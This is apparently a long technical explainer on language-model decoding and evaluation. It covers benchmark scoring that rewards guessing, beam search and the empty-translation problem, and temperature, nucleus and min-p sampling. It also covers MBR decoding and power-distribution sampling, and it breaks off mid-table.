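Developers choose models and training methods largely by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks reward the wrong reply when a model is uncertain. The usual rule gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or for "I don't know". At 80% confidence, "yes" earns 0.8 points on average, sampling earns 0.68, and "I don't know" earns 0. "Probably" earns the same as "yes" if the grader reads it as a "yes", and otherwise may earn nothing.

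Kalai and colleagues prove that when answers are graded right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know", abstaining is never optimal, whatever the model believes about the possible answers. Even a model with no information about someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing the date, while abstaining always scores zero. The researchers checked ten popular benchmarks, and nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though its rubric might still rank an admission of ignorance below a reply containing some false claims.

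The scoring rule can also change which of two real models looks better. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), a later version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, but it answers nearly every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

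### Penalties and confidence thresholds

Some human exams deter guessing by deducting points for wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues propose doing this for language models, with the penalty stated in the question. The examiner picks a threshold t between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's confidence in its best answer is c, its expected score for answering is:

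c − (1 − c) × t / (1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives c(1 − t) − (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c − t. So answering beats "I don't know" exactly when c is greater than t. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading sets t = 0, so any confidence above zero justifies an answer.

For the 80% claim, the expected scores are:

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Always "yes" | Sample "yes" or "no" | "I don't know" |
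|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.20 | −0.28 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.00 | −2.20 | 0 |

At t = 0.75 the model should answer "yes", because the expected score is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, but the formula and the *Nature* version give 3.) At t = 0.9 it should not answer, because the expected score is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. Sampling does worse than "yes" in every row, and at t = 0.75 its expected score is negative because it is right only 68% of the time.

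The correct reply therefore depends on the stakes as well as the probability. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. They say OpenAI's published guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking holds whether a wrong answer loses 1 point or 9, so it doesn't settle whether a model should answer at 80%. If a benchmark hides its penalty, the model has to guess how cautious to be, and a model that guesses wrong will lose points even if its probabilities are accurate. Stating the penalty removes this problem and lets a cautious model give answers it would otherwise withhold. For example, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini when the questions stated how they would be scored.

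The *Nature* paper tests whether stated penalties would encourage developers to adopt a simple method of reducing errors. The model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. For a model that samples at 80/20, a single sample is right 68% of the time and wrong 32%. With the agreement check, the model is right 52% of the time, wrong 16%, and abstains 32%. The check halves the errors but lowers accuracy by 16 points, so scoring by accuracy alone discourages its use. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, the check raises the expected score from −0.28 to 0.04.

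Kalai and colleagues found the same pattern in four leading models released in 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), using SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. Without a stated penalty, the check reduced both errors and accuracy. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at all four thresholds in the table above. With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the check they didn't abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below the zero they would have got by answering "I don't know" to every question.

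This kind of grading has no separate score for "probably". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" leaves out other ways of expressing doubt, such as answering "sometime in autumn" when the exact date is uncertain. But if a model follows the rule, asking it the same question at different thresholds reveals its confidence. If it answers "yes" at 0.75 and "I don't know" at 0.9, its confidence must lie between those values, even though it never stated a probability.

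## Why is the most probable text often bad text?

Machine translation systems have long tried to output the single most probable text, which is the mode of the model's distribution over texts. But researchers found that the closer a system gets to the mode, the worse its output often becomes, and sometimes the mode is an empty text. Aiming for the mode seems natural because it works when the only possible replies are "yes" and "no", where always giving the more probable one is right more often than sampling.

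### Beam search

The most probable text is hard to find because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that a vocabulary of 32,000 words allows more translations of up to 20 words than there are atoms in the observable universe. Greedy decoding builds only one of the possible texts, and it can miss the most probable one because the most probable next token may have only improbable continuations.

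For example, suppose a model answers "What did you see?" in exactly two words. It gives "a" a probability of 0.40 as the first word, "the" 0.35 and "my" 0.25. After multiplying by the probability of the second word, the nine possible answers have these probabilities:

| First word | + "dog" | + "cat" | + "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" (0.40) | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| "the" (0.35) | 0.21 | 0.105 | 0.035 |
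| "my" (0.25) | 0.24 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Greedy decoding takes "a" and then "dog", which has a probability of 0.16. Beam search with a width of two keeps the two best partial texts at every step:

1. It scores the three first words, keeps "a" and "the", and drops "my".
2. It extends both with every possible second word, which gives six answers.
3. It keeps the best two, "the dog" (0.21) and "a dog" (0.16). Both are complete, so it outputs "the dog".

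For longer texts, the procedure repeats the last two steps until the best text in the beam ends with the end-of-text token. Beam search finds a more probable text than greedy decoding here because it keeps "the" as a candidate first word, and "dog" is very likely to follow it. It still misses the mode, "my dog" (0.24), because "my" was the least probable first word. A width of three would find it, and a width of one is the same as greedy decoding. Wider beams usually find more probable texts, but not always, because the extra candidates can push out a partial text that would have led to a more probable one.

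### The empty translation

A narrow beam does improve translation. In *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, Britz and colleagues (2017) raised a system's BLEU score from 20.66 to 21.55 by replacing greedy decoding with a beam of three. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences it shares with a human one.

Widening the beam eventually makes translations worse. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested eight language pairs and found that the best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. Beyond that, quality fell in almost every case, mainly because the translations became shorter. Murray and Chiang (2018) report a more extreme case in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*. Widening the beam of a Russian–English system from 10 to 1,000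 lowered its score by more than 20 BLEU points, and 37.3% of the translations at the larger width were empty.

Even a beam of 1,000 may not find the mode, so Stahlberg and Byrne devised an exact search. They first ran beam search to get one complete translation, then explored the alternatives. Because adding a token always lowers a text's probability, they could abandon each partial text as soon as it became less probable than the best complete translation found so far. This search is guaranteed to find the mode, but it is too slow for practical use. They applied it to a model translating 2,169 English sentences into German.

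| Method | BLEU | Missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. This was true of nearly all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Beam search produced good translations only because it usually failed to find the most probable one.

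An empty translation can be the most probable output even when its probability is very low, because a long translation's probability is a product of many factors. If a good translation has 20 tokens with probabilities of about 0.7 each, its probability is about 0.0008. A model that assigns a probability of 0.001 to stopping immediately therefore ranks the empty translation higher.

Length seems to be most of the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required each translation to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many of the results were still less than half as long. But when they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9, slightly better than the 37.0 for beam search on the same sentences. (This test covered only about half of the sentences, because the constrained search was so slow.)

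### Loops in open-ended text

A story can continue in far more ways than a sentence can be translated, and here maximising probability causes trouble even with narrow beams. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, studied GPT-2 Large, a base model with 762 million parameters that OpenAI had trained on web pages. They gave it the openings of real web documents, each at most 40 tokens long, and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. They then compared the continuations with human text on several measures, including these:

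- Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 12 means that the text is as hard for GPT-2 to predict as a draw from 12 equally likely tokens.
- Repetition is the share of passages that end with a phrase repeated at least three times.
- Self-BLEU measures how much the passages overlap with one another, so a higher score means less variety.

| Text | Perplexity | Repetition | Self-BLEU |
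|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% | 0.31 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | 0.50 |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% | 0.44 |
| Sampling at T = 1 | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.28 |

Beam search's perplexity of 1.48 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 68%, compared with 8% for human text. People often choose words to which GPT-2 gives a fairly low probability, while beam search almost never does. In one example about scientists who discover unicorns in the Andes, beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university again and again. Each repetition of a phrase makes GPT-2 give a higher probability to the next one. With a beam of 64 or more, the model stopped immediately after the opening, which is also the most common failure in translation.

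Holtzman and colleagues found that beam search produces text much more probable than human text, so they reject the explanation that its output is bad because it missed better text that was even more probable. A more thorough search would move the output even further from human text. They suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, which makes good writing less predictable than it could be. Sampling had the opposite problem, producing often incoherent passages with perplexity well above that of human text. To fix this, they proposed nucleus sampling, which discards the least probable tokens before drawing.

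Human ratings show the same pattern. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 texts of widely varying probability on a five-point scale. The texts were 30-token continuations, also generated by GPT-2 Large. Ratings rose with log probability up to about −58, which corresponds to an average token probability of about 14%, and then fell.

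For an opening about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, a reasonable continuation had a log-probability of −74, while a much more probable one, at −14, copied the opening word for word. Because the continuations all had the same length, a bias towards short texts can't explain the fall in ratings. The exact turning point comes from only 100 texts and probably applies only to this model and length. Zhang and colleagues found that fewer than 0.5% of the model's samples were more probable than the turning point, so someone who only sampled from GPT-2 would rarely see texts that were bad because they were too probable.

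### The most probable sequence of coin tosses

A distribution's most probable outcome can look very different from its samples, as a biased coin shows. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Heads is the best guess for every toss, so the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has a probability of about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰, which is 11 million times smaller. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences with exactly 60 heads and only one with 100. Nobody will ever see this coin land heads 100 times in a row, and about 97% of the time, 100 tosses will give between 50 and 70 heads.

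When a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is tossed many times, information theorists call the sequences that actually occur "typical". Their average negative log-probability per toss is close to the coin's entropy, 0.97 bits. For the most probable sequence, all heads, it is only 0.74 bits. Similarly, text that always continues with the most probable word is far more predictable than text that people write. Each word may be a sensible choice, but a person almost never makes the most predictable choice 200 times in a row.

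So predicting one toss and producing a realistic record of 100 tosses call for different procedures. "Heads" is the best prediction for the next toss, but a record of 100 heads would be very unrealistic. Most requests for long text are more like the second task, because good text varies in ways that the most probable text does not. However, text that is typical of a model's distribution can still be bad if the model is poor, as the incoherent samples from GPT-2 show.

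### Is the model at fault?

Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, concluding that neural translation systems don't adequately account for whether a translation conveys the meaning of its source. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that this blame was misplaced. (MAP, or maximum a posteriori, decoding means outputting the mode.) The mode is only one of an enormous number of possible outcomes, so a short mode doesn't show that the model underestimates how long translations usually are. Many samples are needed to see what the model has learned.

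They trained systems to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, in both directions, and drew 1,000 sample translations for each source sentence. On sentences from the same source as the training data, the samples together covered between 16% and 58% of the probability on average, depending on the language pair. On new Nepali and Sinhala test sets, they covered less than 1%. In many cases all 1,000 samples were different, so no single translation stood out. Yet the samples resembled human translations fairly well in length and word choice, and more closely than beam search output did. Most source sentences yielded no empty samples, and those that did usually yielded only one in 1,000.

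This is good evidence that the mode represents the distribution badly. Eikema and Aziz go further and call the mode essentially arbitrary because it has so little probability. But low probability doesn't explain why the mode would be bad, so there must be another cause. Any particular good translation of a long sentence also has a tiny probability, and exact search found good translations once Stahlberg and Byrne constrained the length.

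One possible cause is a bias towards short texts. Murray and Chiang added a tuned bonus to the score for each word. With a beam of 1,000, this recovered 22 BLEU points, so most of the loss in quality was due to length. Another possible cause is noise in the training data. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, found that some of the supposed translations in the data were copies of the source sentence. Copies made up 2.6% of an English–French system's output with greedy decoding and 3.5% with a beam of 20. When they blocked translations that overlapped too much with the source, wider beams improved the scores on the clean part of the data. For open-ended text, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found that models repeat themselves more when their training data contains more repetition.

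*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows with a simple calculation that even a perfect model can have a bad mode, or most probable text, if there is noise in the training data. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, but each training example has a probability ε of being one of 10 bad texts instead. Each good abstract then has a probability of (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰, and each bad text has a probability of ε/10. The mode is a good abstract only if ε is below about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion were bad, the mode would be bad, but someone sampling from the model would almost never see a bad text. If there were only 20 good texts, as there might be for the translation of a short sentence, the mode would stay good until a third of the data was bad.

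Other kinds of noise affect samples rather than the mode. Suppose writers have a 10% chance of misspelling each word of a 100-word story. A typical sample from a perfect model has about 10 mistakes, and only about one in 38,000 has none. (The paper's figure is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but that is the chance of misspelling every word.) The mode has no mistakes, because at every position the correct spelling is more probable than any error. Errors that take many different forms therefore show up in samples but not in the mode, which is vulnerable instead to a few bad texts that recur word for word.

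The noise explanation fits the empty translations particularly well. Yoshida and colleagues found that longer source sentences were more likely to have an empty mode, even though the probability of an empty translation fell as sentences got longer. The probability of each good translation fell faster, because more good translations shared the remaining probability. They also searched for the most probable translation of a given length, up to 12 tokens, and the results were nearly always fluent if the length allowed a full sentence.

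In his thesis, *Making the Most of your Model*, Yoshida (2024) agrees with Eikema and Aziz that nobody should judge a model by its mode alone, but he thinks mode-seeking methods can still be useful if they exclude the bad texts. The models may still have had errors. If fewer than one in a thousand training sentences has an empty translation, a model that gives an empty translation a probability of 0.001 overestimates how often this happens, which makes exact search more likely to return one.

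### Choosing the most representative sample

Eikema and Aziz recommend a different decision rule, minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which speech recognition and older translation systems already used. It takes a utility function u(y, h), which measures how good the candidate h would be if y were the correct text, and picks the candidate with the highest expected utility. Since nobody knows the correct text, samples from the model stand in for it. With S samples y₁ to y_S, the rule picks the sample h that maximises:

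(1/S) × Σₛ u(yₛ, h)

MBR picks the sample most similar to the others. Suppose a model produces four translations of a sentence: "the cat is asleep", "the cat is sleeping", "a cat is sleeping" and an empty string. Each appears once, so we can't choose between them by frequency. Let the similarity of two translations be the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The second translation has a similarity of 3/5 to each of the other two sentences and 0 to the empty string, for an average of 0.40. The first and third average 0.31 and the empty string averages 0, so MBR picks "the cat is sleeping".

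Outputting the mode is a special case of MBR in which the utility is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. This rule is reasonable for yes-or-no answers but odd for translation, where a text that differs by one word may be just as good. For the claim with an 80% probability, rewarding only exact matches favours "yes", while scoring replies by their Brier scores favours "80%", if that is one of the candidates.

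Eikema and Aziz tested MBR with 30 samples per sentence, using METEOR, another measure of overlap between translations, as the utility. Averaged over the test sets for all six translation directions, MBR scored 28.8, beam search 28.6, and a single sample 22.4. On average, MBR did better than beam search for Nepali and Sinhala (26.0 against 24.3) and worse for German (34.4 against 37.1). Eikema and Aziz also scored the results with METEOR, which probably gives MBR an advantage. MBR can't output anything better than its best sample, and it takes 900 comparisons per sentence. But the samples contained plenty of good translations. Using the human translation to pick the best of the 30 each time would have raised the average to 32.0.

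### Tasks with few right answers

Searching for the most probable text works best when one good text has most of the probability. The lecture notes *Text Models* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) contrast translating "I love my cat" into German, which has very few good answers, with writing a website about cats. The most probable web page might be "404 Not Found", because missing pages all have the same text while real pages about cats differ.

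The most probable text can be a bad answer even when it's short. Stewart (2016), in *Maximum Likelihood Decoding with RNNs*, imagines someone who is asked what day it is at various times over a few months. They reply "I don't know" 30% of the time and name each of the seven days 10% of the time. They know the answer in 70% of cases, but greedy decoding from a perfect model of their replies would produce "I don't know" every time. This is because the 70% is split between seven answers, each less probable than the single reply "I don't know".

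Beam search still helps larger models with translation, because translation comes close to having one right answer. In *Salute the Classic*, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to translate from German to English. The model scored 41.6 BLEU with a beam of five, compared with 39.2 when sampling at a temperature of 0.1. The gap was much smaller on COMET, which compares meaning instead of exact wording, at 83.9 against 83.5.

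Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the most probable reply to each of 1,000 instructions under the older LLaMA-7B and two fine-tuned versions of it. That reply was empty for 70.7% of the instructions with the base model, 16% with Alpaca, which Stanford researchers had tuned to follow instructions, and 7.7% with Guanaco, a chat model. When the base model's most probable reply wasn't empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with one answer. The tuned models' empty replies were mostly to open-ended requests. Fine-tuning on full replies therefore removed most of the empty ones, but other bad replies remained. For example, Guanaco's most probable reply was often a piece of the prompt.

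Models tuned for a narrow task can also get stuck in endless repetition, even when the task is to transcribe a printed page, which has essentially one correct transcription. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which describes small models specialised in reading text from documents, attributes these loops to several causes, including repetition in the training data and the internal workings of the network. It concludes that changing the decoding method addresses only part of the problem.

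## What do temperature and nucleus sampling change?

The most probable text is often bad, but sampling at a temperature of 1 also works badly for long texts, because sooner or later it draws a token that makes no sense. Developers therefore usually lower the temperature, discard improbable tokens before each draw, or do both. This makes the text more coherent, but the frequencies of the outputs no longer match the probabilities that the model computed.

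### The unreliable tail

At every step a base model gives some probability to every token in its vocabulary, including tens of thousands that would be nonsense in that position. Holtzman and colleagues call these tokens the "unreliable tail". If 40,000 of them share 1% of the probability, any particular one comes up once in four million draws, but one draw in a hundred produces one of them. The probability that a text of 200 tokens contains at least one is:

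1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The average text of that length contains two tail tokens. Even if the tail held only 0.1% of the probability at each step, 18% of the texts would contain at least one.

Training does little to remove the tail. A model that puts 1% of its probability on nonsense tokens and is otherwise perfect has an average loss only 0.0145 bits per token above the minimum, whereas a model that gives a token zero probability has an infinite loss if that token appears. Training therefore barely penalizes a model for leaving a little probability on every token, even though 1% per token makes at least one nonsense token likely in a 200-token sample.

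One badly chosen token also affects everything after it, because the model continues as though a person had written it. In one of Holtzman and colleagues' examples, GPT-2 Large continued a news story about stranded whales. Plain sampling produced the non-existent word "umidauda", apparently a species of bird, and the text then gave the number that had migrated across Australia.

### Top-k, nucleus and min-p sampling

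Lowering the temperature shrinks the tail, but it also makes the sensible tokens less varied. Truncation sampling removes the tail instead. It ranks the tokens by probability, keeps those above some cutoff, divides their probabilities by their total so that they sum to 1, and draws from them. The three best-known rules place the cutoff differently:

- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens.
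- Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, adds up probabilities from the top of the ranking and stops as soon as the total reaches p. The tokens counted so far are the nucleus.
- Min-p sampling multiplies the top token's probability by a fixed fraction and keeps every token that is at least that probable.

Suppose a model gives these (invented) probabilities after two different prompts:

| | "She opened the box and found a" | "Once upon a" |
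|---|---|---|
| Suitable tokens | "letter" 17%, "ring" 16%, "key" 15%, "map" 14%, "knife" 13%, "coin" 12%, "photograph" 10% | "time" 92%, "midnight" 3% |
| Unsuitable tokens | three at 1% each | five at 1% each |
| Top-k, k = 4, keeps | "letter", "ring", "key", "map" | "time", "midnight" and two unsuitable tokens |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9, keeps | all seven suitable tokens | "time" |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1, keeps | all seven suitable tokens (cutoff 1.7%) | "time" (cutoff 9.2%) |

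The first distribution is flat and the second is peaked. Top-k keeps four tokens in both cases, which is too few for the box and too many for the fairy tale. Holtzman and colleagues criticized top-k for this, and no single k solves the problem. Nucleus sampling and min-p adapt to the shape of the distribution, but both discard "midnight", so a model with these settings could never quote the opening line of Poe's "The Raven", "Once upon a midnight dreary".

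Nucleus sampling and min-p differ more at high temperatures if the software applies the temperature before truncating. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker et al., 2024), which introduced min-p, gives the example of a sentence about rainbows that should continue with "light". The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3% at a temperature of 1 and 34.4% at a temperature of 3. At the higher temperature, nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 still allows "water", "a" and "moisture", while min-p with a fraction of 0.1 has a cutoff of 3.44% and allows only "light" and "sunlight".

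Developers have about a dozen truncation rules to choose from. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) point out in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* that almost all of them rank tokens by probability and keep the top of the ranking, so at any given step, one of any two of these rules keeps every token the other keeps. Locally typical sampling is an exception. It keeps tokens whose negative log-probability is close to the distribution's entropy, and at one setting it discarded the most probable token in 8.8% of the steps they logged.

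### How well nucleus sampling worked

Holtzman and colleagues compared their new method with the alternatives on the same GPT-2 task. They measured perplexity, repetition and HUSE, a score that combines the model's probabilities with people's ratings of how typical a text seems. HUSE is higher when generated text is harder to tell from human text. Twenty people rated each of 200 texts per method.

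| Text | Perplexity | Repetition | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Sampling at T = 1 | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Sampling at T = 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 40, T = 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Nucleus sampling had the highest HUSE score and the perplexity closest to that of human text. It clearly beat top-k at the settings common at the time, but its lead over top-k with a well-chosen k was small. Truncation gives most tokens zero probability, so the truncated methods at first had HUSE scores close to zero, even though people liked their output. Holtzman and colleagues therefore mixed 10% of the original distribution back in before computing the scores in the table.

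### Why a cutoff can work

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that a high enough probability cutoff removes every impossible token, meaning one that can never correctly come next, if the model never underestimates a probability by too much. For example, if the model gives every token at least 95% of its true probability, it gives the possible tokens at least 95% in total, because their true probabilities sum to 1. That leaves at most 5% for the impossible tokens, so any token with more than 5% must be possible. In general, if the model's log-probabilities are never too low by more than δ, a cutoff of 1 − e^(−δ) is enough.

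This shows how a limit on underestimates also limits overestimates, but it doesn't justify the cutoffs people use. To guarantee a cutoff of 0.1%, a model would have to give every token at least 99.9% of its true probability, which seems far from achievable. A 5% cutoff would remove every word in a context with a hundred equally good words.

A cutoff also can't keep a good token while discarding a bad one that ranks above it. Finlayson and colleagues trace some of these ranking errors to the softmax bottleneck. The network computes its logits from a much shorter list of numbers, so there are some probability distributions it can't produce. They use the final layer's structure to identify certain tokens that must be possible, whatever their rank. In pilot tests, this method did better than ordinary cutoffs on open-ended text, but only at settings close to greedy decoding.

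### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves both the quality and the variety of text, especially at high temperatures. They tested Mistral 7B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Temperature | GPQA, nucleus | GPQA, min-p | GSM8K, nucleus | GSM8K, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
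| 0.7 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 24.8 | 28.1 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 26.3 | 0 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 24.6 | 0 | 0 |

As the temperature rises, accuracy falls much less with min-p than with nucleus sampling. But GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and min-p's results at temperatures of 2 and 3 mostly show that the model was still producing valid answers. On GSM8K, both methods do best at the lowest temperature, where nucleus sampling is slightly ahead.

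Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence and rejected the claim. They ran a sweep on GSM8K with nine models, most of them in both base and tuned versions, 31 temperatures and up to six settings per method. They compared each method's best score after trying the same number of settings for each. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other methods. When they repeated the sweep with a different prompt format, min-p outperformed the others for 2 of 12 models.

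Schaeffer and colleagues also found problems with the human ratings. Nguyen and colleagues had asked people to rate stories for quality and diversity but left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the total. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 tests of whether min-p beat plain or nucleus sampling at the settings meant to give varied stories. Five were significant at the 5% level, but only one was after correcting for the number of tests. Nguyen and colleagues' original analysis had pooled all the settings, including nucleus sampling with p = 0.1, which is nearly greedy and scored about 2 out of 10 for diversity. Their revised paper includes the missing scores. At a temperature of 1, average quality was 8.02 for min-p, 7.96 for plain sampling and 7.67 for nucleus sampling.

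Part of the disagreement is about what to compare. Nguyen and colleagues defend comparing methods at a fixed temperature because users often choose one, and they cite independent replications of their high-temperature results. Schaeffer and colleagues ask which method gives the best results after tuning. They accept that there is weak evidence that min-p helps at high temperatures, where every method does worse in absolute terms. Both can be right. Min-p seems to be a good safeguard at high temperatures, but there is little evidence that its best output is better than the alternatives'.

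Khanbayov and Kurban's results suggest that small differences between min-p and nucleus sampling would be hard to detect. They ran both on 200 GSM8K questions with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, using the same random draws so that each pair of texts stayed identical until the two rules picked different tokens. Within 1,024 tokens, 93.5% of the pairs had diverged, but accuracy never differed by more than about 2.4 percentage points across eight pairs of settings. Detecting a one-point difference would take roughly 15,000 to 24,000 questions with one answer to each, and the hardest subset of GPQA has 198. They tested only maths and science, though, and truncation rules were mostly designed for open-ended writing.

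### Sharpening tokens and sharpening texts

Lowering the temperature makes probable tokens more probable, but it doesn't always do the same for whole texts. Suppose a text begins with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4). After A there are ten equally likely endings, and after B there is only one. Each text that begins with A has a probability of 0.06, while the one that begins with B has 0.4. Lowering the temperature makes A more probable as the first token, so the most probable text becomes less probable.

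A temperature of 0.5 squares each next-token probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The first token is then A with probability 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. If we square the probabilities of the whole texts instead, each of the ten A texts gets a weight of 0.0036, for a total of 0.036, and the B text gets 0.16. B then has a probability of 0.16 / 0.196, or 82%.

The two procedures shift probability in opposite directions because token-level temperature adds up the probabilities of all the endings before squaring, while whole-text sharpening squares them before adding. As the temperature falls towards 0, token-level temperature always chooses A, while whole-text sharpening always chooses B, the mode. No token-level temperature can reproduce the 82%, since even a very high one raises B to at most 50%. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that such cases exist even if the temperature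 can change at every step.

Truncation also rescales probabilities one token at a time, which distorts the probabilities of whole texts. In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) built versions of top-k and nucleus sampling that rescale only once, over complete texts. These did worse than the ordinary versions in most settings, so the distortion may be part of why truncation is useful.

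### Sampling from the sharpened texts

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, set out to sample from the whole-text version. They raise the probability p(x) of each text x to a power α, usually 4, and call the result the power distribution. Calculating it directly would mean adding up p(x)^α over every possible text. They avoid this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that needs only the ratio between two texts' probabilities:

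1. Start with a text sampled from the model.
2. Pick a random position and generate a new version of everything from there on.
3. Replace the old text x with the new text x′ with probability min{1, [p(x′)^α × q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α × q(x′ | x)]}, where q is the probability of proposing one text from the other.
4. Repeat.

In the A/B example, let α be 2 and let each proposal be a completely new sample at a temperature of 1. The acceptance probability then simplifies to min{1, p(x′)/p(x)}. The procedure always accepts a move from an A text to B, since 0.4 is more than 0.06. It accepts a move back with probability 0.06/0.4, or 15%. In each round, an A text changes to B with probability 0.4, and B changes to an A text with probability 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. In the long run, the procedure is at B for 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.09) of the time, which is the same 82%.

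For real models, Karan and Du extend the text 192 tokens at a time, run ten such rounds after each extension, and make the proposals at a low temperature. They compared the results with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that had trained the same models to solve maths problems. These are the percentages of correct answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition maths (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and science (GPQA):

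| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power distribution | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

A base model can therefore come close to its trained version with no further training. But most of the gain, 19 of the 25 points on MATH500, came from low temperature alone. The method also generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but it kept more variety than GRPO. When Karan and Du drew many answers to each problem and counted it as solved if any was right, their method beat GRPO and, with enough answers, matched the base model.

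These results can be consistent with the finding that the most probable text is often bad, because a power of 4 falls well short of always choosing the most probable text, and maths problems have few right answers. Karan and Du also note that maximising probability isn't necessarily best for reasoning.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later reported less favourable results from comparing the method with sampling at a temperature of 0.6 on three other base models. On MATH500, the method scored 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than that sampling, but about 8 to 12 points lower than the versions trained with reinforcement learning. On harder problems from the AIME, a school mathematics competition, it brought no consistent gain. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition from 7% to 13%, much like the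 failures of beam search.

Some of the trouble may come from the algorithm rather than the distribution it is meant to sample. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the algorithm wastes computation by picking positions at random, because the sharpened distribution differs from the base model's mainly at a few uncertain decision points. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a method that samples the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 of 16 tests.

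### What remains of the possible worlds

At a temperature of 1 with no truncation, the share of samples that describe a given situation estimates the probability the model assigns to it. Other settings change these shares, so they no longer estimate the model's probabilities. Suppose that, for the prompt about coming home to an open front door, the model gives 70% to a forgetful flatmate, 27% to a burglary and 3% to a bear, and that the next token decides which story follows.

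| Setting | Flatmate | Burglary | Bear |
|---|---|---|---|
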